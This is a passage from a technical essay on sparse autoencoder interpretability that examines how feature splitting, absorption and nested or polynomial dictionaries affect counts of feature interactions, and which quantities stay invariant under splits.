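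Ma and colleagues compared six dictionaries at layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B but do not give the dictionaries' sizes in their text. The dictionaries come from a public collection described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). For that layer, the collection includes dictionaries with roughly 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and one million features, each size with target L0s of 10, 50 and 150, along with retrained copies that differ only in their random starting point. The six could therefore differ in size, sparsity, starting point or some mixture of these.

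That comparison tested whether a dictionary that reconstructs activations well also has features whose effects add. Ma and colleagues pooled 1,800 results for each behaviour and measured how often the additive formula got the direction of a change in output wrong. The residual's correlation with these errors was 0.27 to 0.43, while the reconstruction error's was −0.11 to −0.01. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that a sum of single effects will predict behaviour well. Whether R₁ rises or falls with dictionary size remains untested. A researcher could test this with the *Gemma Scope 2* collection by holding the target L0 at 50 and increasing the dictionary size from 16,000 to a million.

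### When the combination changes which features fire

Each of these residuals comes from deleting features on a fixed prompt, so they miss any interaction that has already affected which features fire. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026) looked for such effects by changing the prompt. They started with a noun such as "shovel", added up to five adjectives such as "yellow", and recorded which features fired on the noun each time. If features combined like items in a bag, "yellow shovel" would keep all the features of "shovel" and gain some for "yellow".

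Sufficiently large dictionaries behaved this way on artificial data built from 70 known features. In language models, adding adjectives switched off some of the noun's features, and the feature changes did not match people's judgements of how the meaning changed. If a dictionary has a fixed number of active features, some must switch off whenever others switch on. For other dictionaries, the cause could be composition or absorption, or the network itself may represent a yellow shovel differently.

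Deleting features on the input "yellow shovel" can't reveal an interaction with a feature that "yellow" has already switched off. A dictionary that merges "yellow" and "shovel" into one feature could also have a low residual because it represents their interaction as a single effect. So a low R₁ means that the effects of these features nearly add, but the network could still combine simpler properties non-additively.

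### Building interactions into the dictionary

*PolySAE* takes the opposite approach and gives the decoder explicit terms for combinations, so that a dictionary needs fewer merged features. The encoder is the usual one, but the decoder rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖeᵢⱼₖ

The second sum runs over pairs and the third over triples. Each pair has its own direction bᵢⱼ, and each triple has its own direction eᵢⱼₖ. The learned numbers λ₂ and λ₃ set the overall strength of the pair and triple terms. If both are zero, the model is an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

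Storing a separate direction for every pair in a dictionary of 16,384 features would take about 100 billion numbers in GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries. *PolySAE* instead gives each feature a list of 64 numbers. To find a pair's direction, it multiplies the two features' lists entry by entry and uses the 64 products as weights on 64 shared directions. Triples work the same way, with three lists. This adds only about 3% to the number of parameters, but the pairs are not independent, because changing one feature's list changes the directions of all its pairs.

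This decoder changes what counts as an interaction. A linear readout of the reconstruction has no interactions in an ordinary dictionary, but with this decoder it has one between every two active features whose bᵢⱼ affects the readout.

*PolySAE* measures the strength of each pair's interaction in the decoder as the length of the pair's direction, scaled by λ₂. In GPT-2 Small, among the 10,000 features with the most total activation, this strength had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two features fired together. For an ordinary dictionary, the covariance of two features' activations had a correlation of 0.82 with co-firing. Some of this contrast is expected, because the pair strengths come from the weights alone, while covariance comes from the same activations that determine co-firing. That makes a high correlation almost unavoidable for covariance. The 64 shared directions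 also assign a strength to pairs that never fire together in training, which would weaken any correlation. Still, the low correlation shows that the learned interactions don't merely reflect co-firing.

Those 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs, of which 292,361, or about 0.6%, had a non-negligible strength, though this count depends on a cutoff. GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of those 292,361 pairs on how well text in which both features fired matched their combined meaning. It scored 8,550 of them, about 12%, above 0.9, so at least some of the pairs are easy to interpret.

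A steering experiment with 27 combined concepts tested whether adding the directions of two features to GPT-2's activations made a word for their combination more likely. With directions for "Canada" and "oil", for instance, the model completed a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL". The polynomial dictionary's directions worked better than an ordinary dictionary's for 21 of the 27 concepts. The steering vector was the sum dᵢ + dⱼ, without bᵢⱼ, so the experiment didn't test the pair terms themselves, though the result suggests that training with them improves the single features.

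The pair and triple terms also did little for reconstruction. In GPT-2 Small, with 64 active features each, the ordinary dictionary had a mean squared error of 0.52 and the polynomial one 0.55. So a dictionary with no interactions in its decoder can describe the same activations about as well as one of the same size with hundreds of thousands. The polynomial dictionary was much better for classifying text by a single feature, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 77.9 against 67.1. *PolySAE* varied the dictionary size, from about 2,000 to 16,000 features, only for the classification tests, and counted non-negligible pairs only at the largest size.

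## Which quantities stay the same when features split?

If a larger dictionary only divides up what a smaller one already represented, a quantity that describes the network should be the same in both. The number of interactions changes, but several other quantities stay the same as long as only one child feature fires at a time. If child features fire together, most of those quantities change too. In one type of network, a set of numbers stays the same under every kind of split, but we can calculate them without a dictionary.

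### Testing the candidates on one example

In the earlier example, P splits into three children and Q into two. Suppose P fires on 6% of tokens and Q on 4%, always at strength 1, and they fire together on 1.2% (these rates are invented). The children of P fire on 3%, 2% and 1% of tokens, and the children of Q on 2% each. When P and Q fire together, which child of P is active is independent of which child of Q is active. The six pairs of children therefore fire together on 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.1% of tokens.

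Suppose the interaction between features i and j on a token is fᵢfⱼwᵢⱼ, the product of their activations and a fixed weight. We arrange the weights in an interaction matrix, with a row for each feature on P's side and a column for each on Q's. Before the split, the matrix has a single entry, which we set to 1. After an exclusive split in which children inherit their parents' effects, it has three rows and two columns, and every entry is 1.

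Suppose instead that all the children fire whenever their parents do. Each child of P supplies a third of P's contribution, each child of Q supplies half of Q's, and every entry of the matrix is 1/6. The values below are calculated from the definitions, not measured.

| Quantity | P and Q | Exclusive split | Children that fire together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting pairs | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |
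| Effective number of pairs | 1 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Active interactions per 1,000 tokens | 12 | 12 | 72 |
| Total strength, weighted by activation | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Rank of the matrix | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest singular value | 1 | 2.45 | 0.41 |
| Largest singular value after scaling by activation | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| Additivity residual R₁ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The number of active interactions per token stays the same under the exclusive split because there is still one interaction on each token where P and Q would have fired together. The total strength, which is the sum of wᵢⱼ times the average of fᵢfⱼ, stays the same because the six joint rates add up to 1.2%. Apart from the rank, it is the only quantity in the table that also stays the same when the children fire together, but positive and negative interactions cancel in the sum. Taking absolute values avoids the cancellation,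 but the total then depends on splitting. If Q₁ had an interaction of +2 with every child of P, and Q₂ had −2, splitting would raise the total of absolute values from 0 to 0.024.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Copying a row doesn't change the rank, and neither does dividing a row into parts that point the same way. But measurement error makes the rows slightly different, so nearly every measured matrix has the highest rank its size allows. A researcher using the rank would again need a threshold, this time for how different two rows must be to count separately.

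### Effective numbers

One way to avoid a threshold is to count common items more than rare ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, which compared growing dictionaries to measuring a coastline with ever shorter rulers, does this for features. Let pᵢ be feature i's share of all the activation in a body of text. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The effective number of features, F, equals n when n features have equal shares and is close to 1 when one feature accounts for nearly everything. In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 dictionary features were active at least once, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* gives an effective number of 5,600.

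Splitting still changes F. The children of P have shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so one feature becomes 2.75 effective features. Applying the same formula to each pair's share of the total strength gives 2.75 × 2 = 5.5. The formula belongs to a family that ecologists use to count species, and the other members behave the same way. One ignores the shares and gives 6, and another puts more weight on common items and gives 5.1.

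In the experiment with small networks, F levelled off under a heavier sparsity penalty and kept rising under a light one. The input selected one of three four-bit groups, and the networks had to work out whether that group contained an odd or even number of 1s, so the number of meaningful features was limited. The plateau in F shows that the extra dictionary entries were hardly used, or that splitting had stopped. It does not show that F would have stayed the same if the features had kept splitting. In a separate test on toy models that squeeze 20 known features into five neurons, F correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights, but the agreement weakened when very large dictionaries allowed features to split. The paper recommends using F to compare networks under identical dictionary settings, not as an absolute count.

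It also suggests treating features that always fire together as one. This would deal with the last column of the table but miss exclusive splits, because exclusive children never fire together.

We can describe how quickly the number of interactions grows with dictionary size, just as the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot described how quickly a coastline's measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. If every feature splits into the same number of exclusive children and the children inherit every interaction, the count grows as the square of the dictionary size. Slower growth would mean that splitting was not simply copying interactions.

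### Density, and a random graph that keeps its form

The share of possible pairs that interact stays roughly fixed only if all features split equally. In a dictionary of ten features where only P and Q interact, one of the 45 possible pairs interacts, or 2.2%.

| What splits | Features | Interacting pairs | Possible pairs | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 | 45 | 2.2% |
| Every feature into three | 30 | 9 | 435 | 2.1% |
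| Only P into three and Q into two | 13 | 6 | 78 | 7.7% |
| Only the other eight, into three each | 26 | 1 | 325 | 0.3% |

Common features probably split more than rare ones, so the density of a real dictionary could rise or fall, depending on whether common features also have more interactions.

Network scientists have a similar problem when they group firms into industries, or towns into countries, and want one model to describe the links at every level. Garuccio, Lalli and Garlaschelli (2020), in *Multiscale network renormalization*, looked for a random graph whose formula keeps its form under any grouping. They count two groups as linked if at least one member of the first has a link to a member of the second. In the simplest version of their model, nodes i and j have a link with probability

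1 − exp(−δxᵢxⱼ)

where xᵢ is a positive number belonging to node i, and δ sets the overall density. Links form independently, so the chance that two groups have no link at all is the product of the chances for each pair of members. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is

exp(−δ × (sum of x in the first group) × (sum of x in the second group))

This is the same formula as before, with the x values added up and δ unchanged. Garuccio and colleagues prove that it is the only formula that works for independent links and additive node values, though it can include a factor for each pair, such as distance. They used it to model international trade at several geographic scales.

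Firing rates also add up under an exclusive split, so we can try them as the x values. Let x be the percentage of tokens on which a feature fires, and let δ be 0.05. P and Q are then linked with probability 1 − exp(−0.05 × 6 × 4), or 70%. The six pairs of children have link probabilities from 10% to 26%, and the expected number of links among them is 1.07. If P and Q kept splitting into ever rarer features, the expected number would approach 1.2, whereas under inheritance every further split would multiply the count.

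With inheritance, a split gives every child a copy of the parent's interaction, whereas in the random graph each link belongs to a particular pair of fine nodes, and two coarse nodes are linked if there is at least one link between their children. If interactions in a network worked like the random graph, a researcher could estimate δ from a dictionary of any size and compare the results. I know of no test of this, and there are two reasons to doubt that the model would fit. The children of one feature tend to have the same partners, so their links are not independent. Interactions also have signs, so two fine interactions can cancel and leave no coarse one, while links in the graph never cancel.

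### Why the scaled singular values survive an exclusive split

A matrix is a sum of independent patterns, each the product of a set of row weights and a set of column weights. The singular values are the strengths of these patterns. If every row is a multiple of every other, there is only one pattern, and its strength is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. So the value in the table rises from 1 to √6, or about 2.45, when one entry becomes six entries.

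Scaling the matrix first removes this increase. Let mᵢ be the average of fᵢ² over all tokens, which for a feature that always fires at strength 1 is simply its firing rate. Multiply each row and each column by the square root of its feature's m:

Mᵢⱼ = √mᵢ × wᵢⱼ × √mⱼ

Before the split, the only entry is √0.06 × 1 × √0.04, or 0.049. Afterwards, the six squared entries are 0.0006, 0.0006, 0.0004, 0.0004, 0.0002 and 0.0002. Their sum is 0.0024, and its square root is again 0.049.

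The proof for a matrix of any size takes four steps.

1. In an exclusive split, one child takes the parent's activation on each token and the others are at zero. The children's squared activations therefore add up to the parent's, and so do their averages: 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.06.
2. Each child inherits its parent's row of weights. After scaling, the row of child c equals the row of its parent P times √(m_c/m_P). In the example these factors are √(1/2), √(1/3) and √(1/6).
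3. Put the factors in a matrix S with one row per child and one column per parent, and zeros elsewhere. A feature that doesn't split counts as its own only child. The new scaled matrix is M′ = SM. The squares in each column of S add up to 1 by the first step, and no child has two parents, so SᵀS is the identity matrix.
4. It follows that M′ᵀM′ = MᵀSᵀSM = MᵀM. The singular values of a matrix are the square roots of the eigenvalues of this product, so M and M′ have the same non-zero singular values. The same argument applies to the columns.

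Scaling also keeps the matrix the same when a dictionary halves the length of a feature's direction vector and doubles the feature's activation, which doesn't change the reconstruction. The feature's weights halve and √m doubles, so the two changes cancel in the scaled matrix.

The proof also works if the rows and columns each include all the features. The matrix then has zeros where a feature would interact with itself, and zeros between siblings because they never fire together. In this matrix, a single pair like P and Q produces two equal singular values instead of one.

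Statisticians have long relied on a similar fact in correspondence analysis, a method for finding patterns in tables of counts, such as how many people in each region voted for each party. Merging two proportional rows doesn't change the results, as *Taxicab Correspondence Analysis of Sparse Contingency Tables* (2015) explains. Jean-Paul Benzécri, the method's founder, built it on this principle so that results would not depend on how finely someone had divided the categories.

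### Telling new structure from copies

The scaled singular values stay the same when a split only copies the parent, but they rise if the children have different interactions, and the increase measures how much the children differ. Suppose each parent's weight is the average of its children's weights, with each child counted in proportion to its m. The smaller dictionary's matrix is then M = SᵀM′ on the row side, with a similar factor for the columns. Multiplying by Sᵀ can't lengthen any vector, so the split can't lower any of the singular values.

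The three cases below use the firing rates above. The second also uses the six interactions from the earlier table, where P₁ had 4 and 2 with the children of Q, P₂ had 1 and 0, and P₃ had 0 and −1.

| Interactions of the children | Singular values before | Singular values after |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| The six different values | 0.078 | 0.111 and 0.015 |
| +2 with Q₁ and −2 with Q₂ | 0 | 0.098 |

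The total squared strength is the sum of the squared singular values. In the second case it rises from 0.0060 to 0.0126, so slightly more than half of the final total comes from differences that the small dictionary had averaged away. Most of the total is still in one pattern. In the third case, the larger dictionary has a single clear interaction where the small dictionary had no sign of any.

We can turn the singular values into a count by applying the entropy formula to their squares. Friedman and Dieng (2022) use a similar method in *The Vendi Score* to measure how varied a collection of images or texts is. They build a matrix of similarities between the items and take the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. Merging two identical items into one with their combined weight doesn't change the score. Here, the three cases give effective numbers of 1, 1.1 and 1 after the split,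 whereas counting pairs above a threshold of 0.5 would give 6, 4 and 6. Two unrelated interactions of equal scaled strength would give an effective number of 2.

Measurement errors also raise the singular values, especially the small ones, and a larger dictionary has more entries to measure and fewer tokens for each. Before reading much into a change, a researcher would need to retrain a dictionary at the same size and compare the two sets of values to see how much they vary by chance. As with a direct count, they would also have to allow for the larger dictionary's smaller reconstruction error, which can add new patterns even if no feature splits.

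### When children fire together

The scaled singular value in the last column of the first table falls from 0.049 to 0.020 because the first step of the proof fails. If P splits into two halves that always fire together, each half fires as often as P did. With P's full activation and half its direction, each half has half of P's weight and the same m. The squared row entries then add up to half of what they were, so the singular value falls by a factor of √2.

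A small amount of overlap barely changes the singular value. Suppose P has two equally common children, and both fire at half strength on 10% of P's tokens, while only one fires on the rest. The overlap then lowers the singular value by 2.5%. Some real splits may be close to this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that one of the binary features in GPT-2 Small that split into many smaller ones had at least ten children, which fired on small and mostly disjoint sets of prompts. This is one example from one model, and nobody measured the children's interactions, so we don't know whether they inherited the same interactions.

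Absorption has a less predictable effect. Suppose "starts with S" fires on 10% of tokens and has an interaction of 1 with Q, while "short" fires on 1% of tokens, always along with "starts with S". If "short" has no interaction with Q, full absorption leaves the singular value at 0.063, because the broad feature still fires on 9% of tokens and the narrow one replaces it on the other 1%, as in an exclusive split. But if "short" has an interaction of −1 with Q, the singular value falls from 0.066 to 0.060, because the narrow feature's own interaction cancels the one it takes over from the broad feature.

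The additivity residual, which is the share of the output's variance that a sum of single effects fails to explain, also changes when children fire together. For g = x_P·x_Q it was 1/3. Replace P by two halves, so that

g = ½(x₁ + x₂)·x_Q

and keep each feature with probability one half. There are now two interactions of ½ instead of one of 1. By the theorem from Ma and colleagues, each contributes (1/16) × (½)², so together they contribute 1/32. The variance of g is 1/8, so the residual is 1/4. The number of interactions has doubled while the measure of how much they matter has fallen by a quarter.

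In general, if P divides into n equal parts and Q into k, the residual is

R₁ = 1/(n + k + 1)

When one feature splits into three parts and the other into two, the residual is 1/6. With ten parts each, there are 100 interactions and the residual is under 5%. The network is as non-additive as before, since deleting all of P still removes the whole effect of Q. But independent deletions of ten small parts usually remove about half of P, so the test rarely includes the extreme cases where the interaction is easiest to see. This matters for the low residuals of 2–8% in language models, because a dictionary could get a lower residual by dividing features into parts that fire together, without any change in how the later layers combine them. Deleting related features as a block could guard against this when comparing dictionaries.

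### Adding up interactions after a merge

We can also ask whether the children's interactions add up to the parent's. Game theorists have studied this question for voters. The Banzhaf value measures a voter's power as the average difference the voter makes by joining a random group of the others, each of whom is in the group with probability one half. If two voters agree to always vote together, they become a single player. *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (Lehrer, 1988) singles out the Banzhaf value by how it behaves under such mergers. The merged player's Banzhaf value equals the sum of the two separate ones. *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus, 2010) proves that the Banzhaf value is the only measure that has this property and also gives a player who always adds the same amount exactly that amount.

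The better-known Shapley value doesn't have this property. Suppose three players must all agree for a proposal to pass. By symmetry, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If two of them merge, the game has two players with a value of 1/2 each, so the merging players' combined value falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Their Banzhaf values are 1/4 each before the merger, and the merged player has 1/2, the sum of their earlier values, as the property requires.

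Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, proved the corresponding result for interactions. For two children of P and a partner Q, the proof is short. Write e(·) for the effect of adding Q when the children in brackets are present. Averaging over whether the other child is there gives

I(1, Q) = ½[e(1) − e(none)] + ½[e(1, 2) − e(2)]

I(2, Q) = ½[e(2) − e(none)] + ½[e(1, 2) − e(1)]

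Adding the two lines cancels e(1) and e(2), leaving e(1, 2) − e(none), which is the interaction between Q and the undivided parent. This holds whether the children's effects add, the children can substitute for each other, or they do nothing unless both are present. Any other features in the test only add a further average to both sides.

The averages that Ma and colleagues use are Banzhaf interactions when each feature stays with probability one half. The pair coefficients in the best-fitting pairwise formula equal these interactions, so they also have the property. *Faith-Shap* (2022) proves this equality for the highest-order terms in a formula, and it holds only for those terms.

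With three children, the sum can go wrong. Suppose P has an interaction of 1 with Q, and consider four ways in which its three children could produce P's effect:

| How the children produce P's effect | Each child's interaction with Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Each supplies a third | 1/3 | 1 |
| Any one is enough | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| Any two are enough | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| All three are needed | 1/4 | 0.75 |

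Adding the interactions of two merged children does not extend to three children by merging twice. When children 1 and 2 merge into a block, the block's interaction is the sum of theirs. But the merger also changes child 3's interaction, which was an average over cases where children 1 and 2 could be present or absent separately. In a block, they are either both present or both absent. If any one child is enough, child 3's interaction rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

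The sum of the three children's interactions with Q falls short of the parent's by exactly a quarter of the four-way interaction among the children and Q, measured with everything else deleted. If there is no four-way interaction, the sum matches the parent's. The shortfall can be much larger when a parent splits into more children. If any one of ten children is enough to produce the full effect with Q, each child matters only when the other nine are deleted. Each child's interaction with Q is then 1/512, and the ten add up to about 0.02, compared with 1 for the parent.

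### Reading interactions from the weights of a bilinear layer

So far the examples have assumed that an interaction equals the product of two activations and a fixed weight. In most networks this is at best an approximation. In a bilinear layer it is exact. Many current language models have gated layers, which calculate two lists of weighted sums from the same input, pass one list through a non-linear function, and multiply the lists entry by entry. A bilinear layer leaves out the non-linear function. Each of its outputs is then one weighted sum of the input multiplied by another, and any direction we read from the output has the form

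g(x) = xᵀQx

where Q is a symmetric matrix that comes directly from the weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, call it an interaction matrix.

If the input is a sum of features fᵢdᵢ, two features i and j have an interaction of

2fᵢfⱼ × dᵢᵀQdⱼ

In a bilinear layer, the interaction between two features is the same whichever other features are present, and there are no interactions among three or more. So, at least for a single layer, there is no need to average over backgrounds or count higher-order interactions. Performance is only modestly worse. In a small test, a standard gated model reached the bilinear model's loss with about 6% less training, although the two were almost equal for the same computing time. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing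 the non-linear function during further training, which raised its loss by about 0.05.

One study examined a six-layer bilinear model trained on children's stories, with one dictionary for a layer's input and another for its output. One output feature fires on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. Its 15 strongest interactions resemble a logical AND. Input features that promote words like "bad" interact strongly with input features for negation, and neither kind has much effect on the output feature without the other.

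A count would put all of those pairs on the list, but Q has a simpler structure. A product of two inputs can be written as a difference of two squares:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

A single AND between two directions gives a matrix with one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The matrix for this output feature has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. So the many pairs seem largely to reflect one AND between a sentiment direction and a negation direction, each of which the input dictionary had split among several features. The two corresponding eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of only 0.66, rising to 0.76 for large activations. Pearce and colleagues chose this example by hand, but in three language models, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most output features.

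The eigenvalues of Q depend only on the weights and the direction we read, so splitting the input features doesn't change them. They also don't depend on the text, so a pattern that the network could respond to but that never appears in the text counts as much as one the network uses constantly.

### A set of numbers that no split can change

We can include the text by adding one more matrix. Let C hold the average of fᵢfⱼ for every pair of features, with the average of fᵢ² on the diagonal. The earlier scaling used only that diagonal, which is why it failed when children fired together. Let D have the dictionary's directions as its columns, so that the full interaction matrix is W = DᵀQD. Scaling by all of C instead of by its diagonal gives

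C^½ W C^½ = C^½ DᵀQD C^½

Two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues when multiplied in either order, so we can move the first factor, C^½Dᵀ, to the end. The eigenvalues are therefore those of

Q × DCDᵀ

DCDᵀ is the matrix of average products between entries of the reconstructed activations, leaving out the dictionary's constant vector. It depends only on these reconstructions, so any two dictionaries that produce the same ones give the same eigenvalues, however their features split, fire together, absorb one another or merge.

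Assuming neither P nor Q has an effect of its own, their eigenvalues are 0.030 and −0.018. These are the same in both columns of the first table, where the count is 6. Their sum, 0.012, is the total strength from that table. Merging P and Q into one feature doesn't change the eigenvalues either, because W also has diagonal entries for each feature's own effect, and the lost interaction moves to those entries.

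This complete invariance limits what the eigenvalues can show. Since only the rebuilt activations matter, a researcher could use the network's own activations and skip the dictionary. The eigenvalues would then describe the network and the text, but they wouldn't show which features interact. Each output direction also has at most as many eigenvalues as the activation vector has entries. In the story model that limit is 512, while the 2,048 features in each dictionary form about 2.1 million possible pairs. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* rejected eigenvalues as a way to count features because a network can represent more features than it has neurons, and a method with one number per neuron can't separate them. If a layer had 1,000 unrelated rules about pairs of rare features, all affecting the same output, the eigenvalues would blend them into 512 or fewer patterns.

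The result also does not cover output features. An output feature fires when its weighted sum is large enough, and exclusive children must fire on different tokens, so each child needs its own matrix Q. Training length also matters. When Pearce and colleagues trained five output dictionaries, each for twice as long as the last, the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation achieved by two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59. Comparisons of input dictionaries should therefore use the same output each time, such as the log-odds of a particular next word, rather than the features of another dictionary.

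## Can split features be grouped so that the count settles?

Putting the three children of P back together, and likewise the two children of Q, would reduce the six interacting pairs to one. It would also preserve the information about which features interact, which the eigenvalues of a bilinear layer can't show. One way to do this is to group similar features after training. Another is to train the dictionary so that broad features survive alongside narrow ones, or so that a single unit can hold a whole family of features. A researcher could also look for the dictionary size that describes the activations most compactly. Each of these methods still involves a choice that affects the count.

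### Grouping features after training

Ameisen and colleagues call their single-prompt diagrams attribution graphs. To make the graphs readable, they combined features with similar roles into supernodes. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one supernode might contain all the features related to Texas. If one supernode has 10 features and another has 20, grouping replaces up to 200 connections between them with one.

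Grouping by hand can take one or two hours per graph, so several teams have automated it. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, run each feature on a few prompts that resemble the original and record which words it responds to. Fixed rules then give it a role and a name. A feature that consistently fires on "Texas" is named "Texas", and one that fires on the small word just before "Austin" is named "say Austin". Features with the same role and name form a group.

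For the Dallas prompt, these rules put 458 features into eight groups (28 possible pairs), while a public hand-made version has 21 features in five groups (10 possible pairs). To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo took prompts about the other 49 states, turned down the features for the right answer and turned up the Texas features. The model switched its answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 states with the automatic Texas groups, 38 with the hand-made ones and none with random features. Both groupings pick out features that affect the answer, but the test gives little reason to prefer one number of groups to the other. The rules also contain thresholds that Birardi and Paulo adjusted on a few pilot graphs, and they did not measure how much the groups change when the thresholds do.

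The most encouraging evidence comes from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), which used a language model to describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups, on 15 graphs for Gemma 2 2B. Given only the 50 most influential features in each graph, the language model put an average of 26.9 features into 7.1 groups. Given all the features, it put an average of 207.5 into 8.3 groups. The number of grouped features rose almost eightfold, but the number of groups by only 17%.

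Some of this stability came from the grouping procedure. The language model formed its groups from the top 50 features, and Patel and colleagues told it to create new groups only rarely when sorting the rest. Without a final step that merges and removes groups, the averages were 8.7 and 11.1. The extra features came from the same dictionary and had less influence on the output, so we can't tell whether the number of groups would stay the same in a larger dictionary.

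With other methods, the researcher sets the number of groups directly. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups individual neurons, though its method would also work for dictionary features. It calculates how much each word of the prompt contributes to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next word. Two neurons are similar if they match on both, and a clustering algorithm uses this similarity to divide the neurons into the chosen number of groups. Sixteen groups have 120 possible pairs, and 64 groups have 2,016. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how clearly separated the groups are, 16 groups scored 0.07 and 64 scored 0.19, which gave little basis for choosing between them.

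Grouping works best for children that fire together. Exclusive children may never appear in the same graph, so a researcher who groups features one prompt at a time can't combine them. Arora and colleagues compare neurons over many prompts, but they set the similarity to zero for any two that never appear in the same graph. Two such neurons could end up in one group only through other neurons that resemble both. Comparing written descriptions across prompts might work better, since two exclusive children could have similar descriptions.

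### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, designed it to keep broad features from disappearing. In their main experiments, the levels had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features, and each level included all the features of the one before. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all five levels:

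L(x) = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Here x̂ₖ is the reconstruction from the features up to level k. The first 2,048 features therefore have to reconstruct the activations as well as possible without the others.

This makes absorption costly. In the earlier example, the activation on the word "short" was u + v ("starts with S" plus "short"), and an ordinary dictionary moved all the way to full absorption (δ = 1). Now suppose that "starts with S" is in the first level and "short" is in the second. The first level can supply only (1 − δ)u, so its squared error on this word is 1 + δ². With a penalty of λ on total activity, the loss is

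1 + δ² + λ(2 − δ)

This is smallest at δ = λ/2. If λ is 0.1, the "short" feature takes over only 5% of the broad feature's activity.

Bussmann and colleagues saw this difference in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 features, one feature for female words fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" because a separate "Lily" feature had absorbed that case. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 features had a "Lily" feature and kept the broad one intact.

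In Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka dictionary and 0.49 for an ordinary one. The Matryoshka dictionary needed an average of one feature per first letter, compared with three for the ordinary one. However, its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and it took about 50% longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites similar advantages on a broader benchmark, but cautions that nested training does not fully solve these problems. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, found the opposite for first letters in GPT-2. Average absorption was 37.5% for a Matryoshka dictionary and 25.3% for the same type of ordinary dictionary that Bussmann and colleagues used. The two comparisons differ in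 model, layer and sparsity, so the reason for the conflicting results is unclear.

A researcher could count interactions one level at a time, starting with those among the first 2,048 features, then adding those that involve the next 4,096, and so on. Bussmann and colleagues did not do this. Suppose P and Q are in the first level, their children are in the second, and each child adds only what distinguishes it from the average of its siblings. As before, suppose an interaction is the product of two activations and a fixed weight, and the six combinations of children are equally common. If every combination had an interaction of 1 in an ordinary dictionary, the interaction between P and Q would account for all of it in the leveled dictionary, so the second level would add nothing and the count would stay at one.

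The six values in the earlier table range from 4 to −1, so there the second level does add something:

| Pair | Interactions |
|---|---|
| P with Q | 1 |
| Children of P with Q | 2, −0.5, −1.5 |
| P with children of Q | 0.67, −0.67 |
| Children of P with children of Q | between −0.33 and 0.33 |

The nested dictionary has one interaction larger than 0.5 in size at the first level and five after the second. An ordinary large dictionary would have four, so nesting doesn't reduce the count. Its advantage is that the first entry doesn't change when the dictionary grows, and the new entries measure how the children differ.

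This works only if the broad feature is in an earlier level than its children, which depends on the level sizes the trainer chooses. In the Gemma dictionary, the last level adds 34,816 features, more than half the total. These features are all in the same level, so they can split and absorb one another much as they would in an ordinary dictionary.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some features may split because one direction isn't enough to represent them. The circle on which GPT-2 places the days of the week, for example, takes two dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a lower bound on how many single directions a dictionary needs for such a feature. Suppose the feature has strength t and can point anywhere in a d-dimensional space, and the dictionary can use only k directions for it at a time, where k is less than d. To keep the error below ε everywhere, the dictionary needs at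 least

C(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

directions, where C does not depend on ε.

The formula follows from a rough count. N directions give about N^k combinations of k. Each combination perfectly reconstructs the points in a k-dimensional slice, and the points within ε of that slice make up about (ε/t)^(d−k) of the total. To cover every point, N^k must therefore be at least about (t/ε)^(d−k).

If we allow an error of 10% and use one direction at a time, the bound, leaving out C, is 10 directions for a two-dimensional feature, 100 for three dimensions and 100,000 for six. Six directions would reconstruct the six-dimensional feature perfectly if they could all fire together. But Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that a penalty on total activity favours extra directions even then, in line with Dorrell's argument.

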